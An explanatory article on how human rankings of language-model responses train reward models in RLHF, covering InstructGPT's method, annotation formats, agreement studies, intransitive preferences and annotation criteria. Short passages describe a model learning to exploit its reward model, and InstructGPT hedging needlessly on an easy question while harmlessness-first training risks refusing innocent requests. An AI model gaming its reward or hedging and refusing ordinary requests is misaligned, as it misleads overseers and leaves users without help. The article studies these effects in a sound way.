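# Ranking AI Responses to Train Reward Models: Criteria, Method and Reliability

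## What a ranked comparison is, and the moon landing example

A language model is a program that writes text, and a ranked comparison is a person's judgement about which of its texts are better. The person reads a *prompt*, the request that someone gave the model, and then two or more *responses*, the texts the model wrote for it. Most researchers call this person an *annotator*, a labeler or a rater. With two responses, the annotator picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a *comparison*. With three or more, the annotator orders them from best to worst, possibly with ties, and the order is a *ranking*. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, higher for responses that annotators would probably prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score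 highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Researchers developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and a few years later used it to train models to summarise text. OpenAI then applied it to requests of almost any kind, and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) introduced the system, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described it in full.

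### A prompt that GPT-3 did not answer

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI was then selling to software developers. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word in a large collection of text from the internet. To show what this training left out, OpenAI's announcement opened with both models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by three similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT produced one sentence, which began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and went on to say that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

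GPT-3 responded as it was trained to. A line like the moon landing prompt could easily come from a web page that lists topics for a teacher, where the next line would be another topic. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 treats the prompt as "text on a random webpage" and guesses at the pattern. A textbook draft by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, which appears in the lecture slides of O'Connor's *Instructions and Alignment* (2025), gives a second example. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model wrote, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are likely continuations, but neither helps the person who typed the prompt.

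GPT-3 probably already had the knowledge. OpenAI described the further training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but that users found hard to bring out by careful wording. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original run, too little to teach the model much that was new. It mostly had to teach GPT-3 to select, from all the texts it could write after a given prompt, the one the user would want.

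### Why people compare responses

Training by reward needs a measure of how good each response is. The rules of chess provide one, but nobody has a formula for scoring an explanation of the moon landing. The obvious candidates fail; for example, a formula that rewards short words and short sentences, the usual stand-in for simplicity, would give a high score to a response that explains nothing, such as "Explain evolution to a 6 year old".

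Another candidate is to write a model answer and count how many words a response shares with it. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, works roughly this way. In a 2020 paper on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues pointed to criticism that ROUGE scores correlate poorly with human judgement, and said they thought it difficult to measure a summary's quality without people. Kuhlmann's *LLM alignment* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces the passage. The moon landing prompt shows the difficulty, since one good explanation might be about a big rocket and another about footprints in the dust, and the two could share hardly any words. OpenAI turned to human preferences for much the same reason, saying that the problems it wanted to solve were "complex and subjective" and that simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

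People could instead write good answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI did this as the first step of its method, but imitation has limits. Kuhlmann notes that good answers are expensive to collect, that many tasks have no single correct answer, and that imitation penalises a model word by word although many mistakes lie in the reply as a whole. *RLHF & InstructGPT* (2025), another set of lecture slides, illustrates the second limit with a poem about the sea. A hundred people would write a hundred different poems, some better than others, and a model that learns to copy one of them doesn't learn which are better.

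The same slides give the method's basic premise, that people are much better at comparing two answers than at writing one perfect answer. This is surely right for the moon landing pair. Almost anyone can see that InstructGPT's sentence is better than GPT-3's list, including people who would struggle to explain a space flight to a small child. It is less clear how far the premise holds when both answers are decent. Kuhlmann also lists the inconsistency of human preferences as a difficulty, and comparing answers does not remove it.

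In a comparison, the annotator also doesn't have to choose a score. Two annotators may agree that InstructGPT's sentence is better even if one would rate it 5 out of 7 and the other 7. Ouyang and colleagues did collect ratings from 1 to 7, but they used them to evaluate finished models and trained the reward model on rankings.

A comparison doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. A 2026 University of Washington lecture, *RLHF, Alignment*, puts two short descriptions of the university side by side for students to choose between. The longer, more detailed one claims that the university's buildings hold 20 billion square feet of space. The main campus covers 800 acres, so that much space would require more than 570 storeys covering the entire campus. One annotator might reject that description for the absurd figure and another for being long-winded, but their comparisons would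 be identical.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page. For the first version, the annotators had to write prompts themselves because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything like an instruction.

In the first step, annotators wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the responses they would want to see. For the moon landing prompt, an annotator would write a short explanation suitable for a child. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Lambert writes in course slides on RLHF that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and replies, teaches it the format of following instructions, and that a reward model then learns to score quality. After the first step, the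 model tends to answer a request instead of adding more text to it, but its training has included only answers that someone thought were good, without worse ones for comparison.

The second step supplies the worse responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine responses, most of which came from models that had been through only the first step. The team also built the reward model from such a model. They removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single score. Training raises the score of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. Only the differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable values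 inside a model, while the largest version of InstructGPT had 175 billion. The smaller size saved computing power, and the team had also found that training a full-size reward model could be unstable.

In the third step, **reinforcement learning**, the language model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The team used about 31,000 prompts in this step, and no annotator judged any of the responses. The purpose of a reward model is to score as many new responses as the training requires, based on judgements that people made once on a limited set.

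Because of that substitution, the language model can learn to give responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model's word choices moved away from those of the first-step model. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because the new training had lowered performance on several academic tests. Developers can repeat the second and third steps by having annotators rank responses from the newest model and training a new reward model on those rankings.

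Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, at the same size, in 85% of cases. Annotators even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The figures in OpenAI's announcement also allow a rough separation of the effects of demonstrations and rankings. The steps that use rankings roughly doubled one measure of truthfulness and made another worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, GPT-3 scored 0.224, the model trained on demonstrations alone 0.206, and InstructGPT 0.413. On tasks where a response should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time, the model with demonstrations alone 8%, and InstructGPT 17%.

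In 2026, human rankings are one of several sources of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a June lecture by Krishna and Ma (2026), places human feedback and feedback from AI annotators in the same stage of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as with an explanation for a six-year-old.

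### Four responses in order

Ouyang and colleagues drew their three steps as a diagram, in which four boxes marked A to D stand for responses that annotators rank. Their example is the moon landing prompt, and each box holds only the opening words of a response:

- A: "Explain gravity..."
- B: "Explain war..."
- C: "Moon is natural satellite of..."
- D: "People went to the moon..."

In the diagram, the annotator's order is D > C > A = B. D probably comes first because it is the only one that answers the request. C probably comes second because it is true and at least concerns the moon, though it leaves out the landing, and "natural satellite" is a hard phrase for a small child. A and B fail in the same way as GPT-3's list did. An annotator who thought gravity was closer to the subject than war might put A ahead of B, but this one judged the difference too small to matter.

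This ranking contains five preferences (D over C, D over A, D over B, C over A and C over B) and one tie, between A and B. It doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The ranking would be the same whether D was far better than C and C only a little better than A, or the annotator found C nearly acceptable and A and B worthless.

It is also an easy ranking, because three of the four responses do not do the task. Ranking became harder with later models. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a study of models that learned from AI feedback based on written principles, includes three responses to the same moon landing prompt, and all three answer it. The first gives four bullet points about Apollo 11, then asks whether this helps to summarise the landing for a 6 year old, a question apparently meant for an adult. The second is a five-sentence paragraph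 that mentions a flag and moon rocks and includes a moral about hard work. The third gives the year 1969, names Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, and calls the landing "an important milestone in space exploration".

InstructGPT's sentence from 2022 would make a fourth response. It uses the plainest words of the four, but it leaves out that anyone landed or walked on the moon, and it is one sentence instead of the few requested. Annotators might rank it first if they care most about whether a child can follow it, or last if they care more about the facts of the landing.

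## How an annotator ranks several responses

### One task from start to finish

An InstructGPT annotator worked on one prompt at a time, on a web page with buttons to submit the work or skip the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to first do their best to infer what the prompt's author wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Some prompts state the task outright, as the moon landing prompt does, while others only imply it, for example by giving two stories about a frog and leaving the model to write a third.

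Annotators marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator could interpret a prompt differently from how the user meant it. Even the moon landing prompt leaves the user's purpose unclear, since the user might be a parent who will read the answer aloud or a teacher who wants material to adapt.

Next, the annotator went through the responses one by one, giving each an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and filling in a set of yes-or-no fields. Ouyang and colleagues list eleven fields, though they changed the set during the project. Some record whether the response fails to follow the instruction, breaks a constraint in the prompt or makes things up. Most of the others concern harm, such as violent content or bad advice. The team had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the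 question because annotators had to speculate about how someone would use the text. Most fields are easy to fill in for InstructGPT's one-sentence response about the moon landing, but the one about constraints is harder.

The annotator scored every response before ranking them on a separate page with a column for each rank. Ouyang and colleagues show this page with five summaries of an article about parrots and columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". They encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but left ties out when training the reward model. Separate written instructions explained what should count as better.

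The annotator ranked the responses after reading and scoring each one. The ranking was therefore probably more careful than a first impression, but it probably also followed the scores closely.

Ouyang and colleagues took most responses from models that had learned only from demonstrations, and the rest from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Models with such similar training can easily produce responses of similar quality, so some of the choices between them must have been difficult.

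### What each format records

OpenAI's researchers had tried other formats first. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators four responses and asked only for the best, so that annotators had to read and understand the prompt just once for all four. The team had also tried asking for numerical scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators two summaries at a time and asked them to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Ouyang and colleagues went back to larger sets to collect comparisons faster.

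*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset for which volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message. Best-worst scaling takes less work than a full ranking because the annotator picks only the best and worst items in a set. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used this method with sets of four, where the two picks determine the order within five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two items.

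In a graded choice between two responses, the annotator also records how much better the preferred one is. Some datasets combine this with separate scores for each response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes instructions for an AI judge to score each response's helpfulness and then compare the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. That scale has no midpoint, so a judge using whole numbers can't declare a tie.

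The four moon landing responses from OpenAI's diagram, which the annotator ranked D > C > A = B, show what each format keeps.

| Format | What the annotator would record | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | D over C | Everything about A and B |
| Graded choice between two | D much better than C | Everything about A and B |
| Best of four | D over A, B and C | The order of A, B and C |
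| Best and worst of four | D best, B worst | The order of A and C, and the tie between A and B |
| Ranking with ties | D, then C, then A and B together | How large the gaps are |
| Separate scores | For example 7, 3, 1 and 1 | Any difference too small for the scale |

In the fourth row, the annotator has no preference between A and B, but the format requires a single worst response. The annotator has to put one of them last, and the data will then show the other as better.

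Separate scores give both an order and the size of the gaps, so they seem like the richest format, but annotators use the scale differently. Suppose a lenient annotator gives D a 7, C a 5, and A and B a 3 each, while a strict one gives D a 4, C a 2, and A and B a 1 each. They rank the responses identically but disagree on every score. If the first annotator had scored only C and the second only D, C would have come out ahead by 5 to 4, although both prefer D.

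A ranking avoids this problem because it uses only the order in which one annotator places the responses. But it can't show whether the annotator considers D excellent or average, or whether the best explanation of the moon landing is better than the best response to another prompt.

### The same items, scored and compared

To find out whether scoring or pairwise comparison gives more consistent judgements, researchers need the same people to judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) with 150 Chinese paintings (50 of flowers and birds, 50 landscapes and 50 of figures). Each group of paintings had its own five specialists, who first scored every painting in the group from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition, brush technique and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs,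 choosing one or declaring a tie on each quality. Each specialist judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their group. In total, the specialists gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured how well the five rankings matched. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of group and quality.

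Some of that gap could come from the amount of data, since each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but got only one score per quality from each specialist. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement on individual choices. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. All five specialists made the same choice on 42.4% of pairs in direct comparisons and 28.7% when the choices came from their scores.

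The specialists differed widely in how they used the scale, like the lenient and the strict annotator above, even though the researchers had shown them reference paintings for each level. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings to which they gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the tasks was a weakness, because all the specialists scored the paintings first and so knew them better by the time they compared pairs. This could explain part of the advantage of comparison, though it is hard to see how it would explain the differences in how they used the scale.

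It is less clear that the result holds for text. A viewer can take in two paintings almost at once, but an annotator has to read one response and remember it while reading the next. The best comparable test on text found a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. The same three people judged each translation in every format. When they marked errors in one translation at a time, agreement on which of two was better was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German, on a measure where 0 is again chance. When they saw two translations side by side and simply chose, on a five-point scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, agreement was 0.24 in both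 directions.

Agreement rose further, to 0.25 for Chinese and 0.36 for German, when the translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in each. Song and colleagues suggest that simply choosing the better translation forces people to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once, and that marking errors makes the decision clearer. If that is right, the yes-or-no fields in InstructGPT's interface may have made the rankings more consistent, because annotators had already looked for particular faults. However, Song and colleagues didn't test rankings of more than two translations.

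The format can also change which response wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same responses to written instructions. In 500 comparisons by people, the two formats gave different results about 59% of the time. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The formats favoured opposite responses in 14% of the 500 comparisons, or about a third of those in which both formats produced a clear winner.

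Some of these reversals are surely ordinary disagreement that would appear even if people judged twice in the same format. But the annotators' explanations suggest that the format also matters. In one case, annotators who chose between two responses preferred a dense one because the other seemed dull, while those who scored the responses separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

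Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on an AI annotator's scores and another on its choices between two responses. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and people judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When people chose the better of two responses, the choice-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were about 4 points with the choice-trained model and 5 with the score-trained one. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

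### Time and fatigue

Comparing every response with every other is slow. In the painting study, the specialists spent about 7 hours scoring paintings and 108 hours comparing them in pairs. A single judgement took a similar time in both formats, typically 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair, but there were far more pairs than paintings. An annotator can avoid most of this work by ranking. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but an annotator who ranks them can read each response once and place it in the order so far.

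*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) tested a sorting method on 50 medical images. It needed 209 judgements on average, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. People who faced all 1,225 also spent much less time on each one, possibly because they knew how much work was still ahead. This is weak evidence that a heavy workload makes annotators hurry.

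Annotators who compare texts spend much of their time reading. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people and found that comparing captions was not significantly faster than scoring them, since a comparison takes about twice as much reading. However, the participants found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. For long responses to difficult questions, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that choosing between two responses took an average of 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to only 455 seconds, presumably because they had already read and compared the responses.

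At about 210 seconds per response, ranking nine responses would take around half an hour if the time grew in proportion to their number. It might well grow faster, because the annotator has more to remember and may need to reread earlier responses. Short explanations for a child would take far less time.

Annotators' reports may not reflect the extra effort. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) asked crowd workers to answer questions and, in some versions, to predict other people's answers. The workers took longer when they had to predict others' top choice than when they predicted nothing, and longest when they had to predict a full ranking. Yet they rated all the versions as about equally difficult. In OpenAI's survey of 19 InstructGPT annotators, six agreed that the task was repetitive and seven disagreed, which is little evidence of how attentive they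 were. None of these studies varied how many responses people ranked, so we don't know whether annotators read the ninth response as carefully as the first.

### When preferences go in a circle

A ranking assumes that the annotator's preferences are **transitive**: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Heights work this way, but preferences need not, especially when the items differ in several respects. Consider three more explanations of the moon landing:

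- E: "In July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended to the lunar surface in a landing module, collected samples and returned to Earth."
- F: "Three men got in a big rocket. It flew for days. Then all three men walked on the moon. They picked up rocks. They put up a flag. Then they came home."
- G: "Astronauts flew to the moon and lived there for a year."

E is accurate but uses hard words. F uses the simplest words and is the longest, and it contains a mistake, since one of the three men stayed in orbit. G is short and fairly simple, but mostly false. Ranked on each quality separately, with 1 as the best and shorter counted as better, they come out as follows:

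| Explanation | Accuracy | Simplicity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose an annotator prefers whichever explanation is better on two of the three qualities. E beats F on accuracy and length, F beats G on accuracy and simplicity, and G beats E on simplicity and length, so the preferences form a cycle. In practice most people would give accuracy more weight and reject G outright, but the rule isn't absurd, and the annotator applies it consistently.

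A ranking is no evidence that the annotator's preferences were transitive, because it can't record a cycle. If the annotator judges the three pairs of explanations separately, the data will contain E over F, F over G and G over E, and anyone who checks can find the cycle. Ranking the explanations in the order E, F, G keeps the first two preferences but reverses the third. Starting with F or G only changes which preference is reversed, and a three-way tie drops all three.

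A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent the cycle either, because E would need a higher score than F, F a higher score than G, and G a higher score than E. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes this as a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for converting score differences into preference probabilities.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a preference model that can represent cycles. To test it, the researchers took real responses that already had separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and let different qualities decide different pairs. This produced cycles much like the one above, but because the researchers built them deliberately, they don't show how often people's preferences form cycles.

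Cycles are uncommon but not negligible in the studies that have counted them. In the painting study, between 0.10% and 4.47% of a specialist's triples violated transitivity. But the specialists judged one quality at a time, so they had less room to switch between criteria than annotators judging a whole response. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a violation rate of 10.8% when the annotator was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The rate was 8.5% when the model judged only how well responses followed instructions.

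Cycles can also appear when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank E, F and G, one only by accuracy, one only by simplicity and one only by length, as shown in the three columns of the table. Two of the three then prefer E to F, two prefer F to G, and two prefer G to E. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's contradictory choices may similarly come from a mixture of several consistent orderings.

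Anyone who merges rankings from several people has to deal with such conflicts. Kilcher and colleagues combined their volunteers' rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts the clearest majorities first and ignores any later majority that would create a cycle.

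## The criteria annotators are told to apply

The written instructions for InstructGPT's annotators changed during the project, partly because some passages turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues published much of the version for the final evaluations, in which annotators judged the finished models. In that version, they told annotators to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless.

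### Helpful, truthful and harmless

A **helpful** response follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. It answers the question they meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and it doesn't ramble or invent context. For example, if a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the response shouldn't assume that they can't come this time but are free next weekend. The instructions allow invention when the user clearly wants it, as in a request for an email to Socrates.

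A **truthful** response contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. The instructions give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The response should say that she didn't go to jail, because calling the reason unclear would be misleading.

A **harmless** response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, and doesn't damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice is harmful. Violent content is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it, so a murder in a crime story the user requested doesn't count against the response.

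For the moon landing prompt, harmlessness hardly matters. Truthfulness covers the facts of the landing, and helpfulness has to cover everything else, including whether a six-year-old could follow the explanation. The instructions mention "clear language" but give no way to test whether an answer is simple.

### When the criteria conflict

For most tasks, the evaluation instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Annotators should rank a less truthful or less harmless response higher only if the difference is slight, the response is much more helpful, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

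When two responses are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the annotator should rank lower the one more likely to harm the people whom the task will affect most. If the task doesn't make this clear, the annotator should declare a tie. In borderline cases, annotators should ask themselves which response they would prefer to get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

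These rules applied to the final evaluations. While annotators were labelling the training data, the team had them treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. That difference can reverse a preference. Take explanation E from the previous section, which is accurate but uses hard words, and a new one, H:

- E: "In July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended to the lunar surface in a landing module, collected samples and returned to Earth."
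- H: "Some people flew to the moon in a big rocket. They walked around and picked up rocks. They didn't need space suits, because the moon has air just like ours."

H uses plain words and gives the few sentences the user asked for, so an annotator who puts helpfulness first would probably prefer it. Under the evaluation rule, E ranks higher even if that annotator considers H much more helpful and the stakes low, because H's claim about air is a serious mistake and the exception therefore doesn't apply.

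A false explanation arguably doesn't help a child who wants to know about the moon, in which case H loses under both rules. In the instructions, accuracy and helpfulness are separate criteria, but annotators may not judge them separately when they read a response as a whole.

The ranking also depends on how serious the mistake is. Explanation F, from the previous section, is as simple as H but wrongly says that all three astronauts walked on the moon, when one stayed in orbit. Many annotators would call that mistake slight and so rank F above E under both rules. The instructions don't define "slightly" or "much", so two careful annotators could apply the same rule and rank E and F differently.

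Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They still put helpfulness first in training, because putting the other two first involved difficult design decisions that they left to later work. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests and might learn to refuse innocent ones too. How much it should refuse also depends on the application.

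The choice probably had a downside. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed the user's instruction, even if this could lead to harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic, another AI developer, avoided the conflict by collecting two datasets. For one, annotators asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Annotators therefore didn't have to weigh help against harm, but the two goals conflicted again when the researchers trained one model on both datasets. The researchers believed this was partly because the annotators' choices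 had steered the second set of conversations towards harm.

More recent guidelines often have annotators record the two separately. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with AI agents that handle personal information, has annotators tick whether each response leaks or omits information, then choose between the two responses and explain the choice in terms of what would feel invasive or unnecessary to the person whose data it is. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators check each response on its own against "bottom-line constraints" such as safety and factual grounding before they compare whole responses. Separate records let a developer change the priorities later without having the responses ranked again.

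*HelpSteer3-Preference* filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation, so annotators should rarely have to weigh helpfulness against harm. This makes their task easier, but a reward model trained only on such data gets little evidence about when a refusal is the better response.

Some guidelines still put helpfulness first. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies that collect rankings, tells annotators to rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order". It also asks them to write down any trade-off they made, such as ranking a more accurate response first even though it could do some harm.

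OpenAI has since used a different kind of rule for its models. The April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how models should behave and is not a guide for annotators, says that broad goals are too general to settle conflicts between them. It instead sets out a chain of command, under which the model obeys users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or extra caution (OpenAI, 2025). This rule removes the need to weigh help against harm in every case, though someone still has to decide where each category ends.

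### How an instruction may have taught hedging

Instructions can also have unintended effects. A user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The answer began with a disclaimer that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin. The possibility that the pumpkin might break appeared only at the end. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

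They suspected their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. Annotators may therefore have preferred responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly even on easy questions.

This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. They didn't count how often the model hedged, and they picked the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the problem. To test it, they would need to give the instruction about humility to only one of two groups of annotators, have both groups rank the same responses, and train a reward model on each group's rankings.

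The habit could spread even if annotators chose well, though. GPT-3's response to the same prompt contains the confident claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Annotators were right to prefer cautious responses if many of the confident ones they saw were this wrong. But a comparison doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the reward model's training data doesn't show that they preferred caution only because the alternative was false.

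The evaluation instructions printed in the paper don't mention humility, and their Clinton example warns against a vague reply. So annotators may have had one instruction that favoured hedging and another that discouraged it.

A criterion can avoid the problem by requiring the right amount of confidence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a prompt that tells its AI annotators to score whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. Words such as "probably" count as signs of uncertainty but earn nothing by themselves. The pumpkin response should lose marks by this standard because it expresses great uncertainty about something fairly predictable. However, annotators have to know the right answer to apply this criterion, which is harder than noticing a modest tone.

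### Whose preference the annotator records

InstructGPT's annotators had written criteria, but they also had to infer what the user wanted and, in borderline cases, ask which response they would rather receive themselves. A choice can therefore reflect the written criteria, a guess about the user's wishes or the annotator's personal taste, and these can conflict. An annotator who applies the truthfulness criterion strictly will rank E above F. One who pictures a parent reading to a child will probably choose F. One who follows personal taste might choose E because it gives the names and the date.

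Annotators usually know little about the user. Ouyang and colleagues note that their annotators couldn't see the context in which someone would use a prompt or a response. They also acknowledge that their models were aligned with their own preferences as well as the annotators', since they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They call for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

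Some guidelines explicitly ask annotators to judge by personal taste. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) draws partly on InstructGPT's guidelines but defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has participants choose the answer they would prefer to receive, and its instructions avoid suggesting that a more personalised answer is better. Taste suits that study, which is about how people want a model to use what it remembers about them. Taste is a weaker guide to the moon landing prompt, because the annotator is neither the parent nor the child.

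*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), by contrast, explicitly told its six annotators that correctness was not the criterion. They read a description of an imaginary user and a coding prompt, then judged which of two responses served that user better. They compared the responses on seven qualities, such as clarity and cognitive load, before giving an overall preference. This approach separates how well a response suits the user from whether it is right, but the resulting preferences would be a poor basis for a reward model without a separate check for correctness.

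Other guidelines have annotators consider what the user needs without excluding accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators compared long research reports written by AI. They first had to write down what the query asked for, including the intended audience and tone. They then read each report in full on its own, and reread the reports side by side before choosing. The researchers imposed this order because annotators often settled on a preference after skimming a few paragraphs. In the moon landing example, an annotator who has just written "six-year-old, a few sentences" is probably less likely to choose the most informative response by habit.

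The annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* shows annotators an analysis of the user's intent instead of leaving them to interpret the request themselves. This saves effort and may make judgements more uniform. However, the analysis comes from the model being trained. If the analysis is wrong, annotators may accept it and prefer a response based on the same mistake.

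### Open instructions and a criterion for each item

Anthropic's annotators had far less guidance than OpenAI's. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

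The argument for open instructions is that people can recognise good qualities that nobody thought to write down. The main weakness is that each annotator may decide differently what makes a response good. Anthropic's researchers added to their open instructions that "lying isn't helpful" and asked annotators to reward only responses that were both honest and helpful. Annotators still often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have checked by clicking on them. They chose the same response as the researchers only about 63% of the time. The open instructions may not be the main reason for this low agreement, because the researchers also did little to select annotators for their judgement.

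A middle course is to define a few qualities in detail and use them for all prompts. In *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with written criteria for every level of each scale. An annotator can then record that response E is more complex than response F without deciding whether complexity is bad. That depends on the prompt, since a historian might want the more complex response.

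The most specific approach is to write new criteria for each pair of responses. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark, a set of test cases for reward models, that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each case consists of a prompt, two responses, a criterion and a label marking which response is better by that criterion or marking them as equal. The guidelines required annotators to examine both responses and write one or more full sentences, each describing a specific quality on which the two could be compared. The text pairs had an average of 2.7 criteria each.

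With this format, the same pair can have opposite labels under different criteria. F beats E on "The response uses only words that a six-year-old knows" but loses to E on "The response names the people who took part". An open comparison would record only one of these preferences.

Writing good criteria proved difficult. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. "The response is good" would presumably be too vague, and "The response mentions Buzz Aldrin in its second clause" too specific. They discarded another 15% because the annotators disagreed about which response was better, which left 3,725 pairs. The annotators were three doctoral students in computer science who also co-wrote the paper, so they probably understood the task unusually well. A larger, less specialised team might have to discard more.

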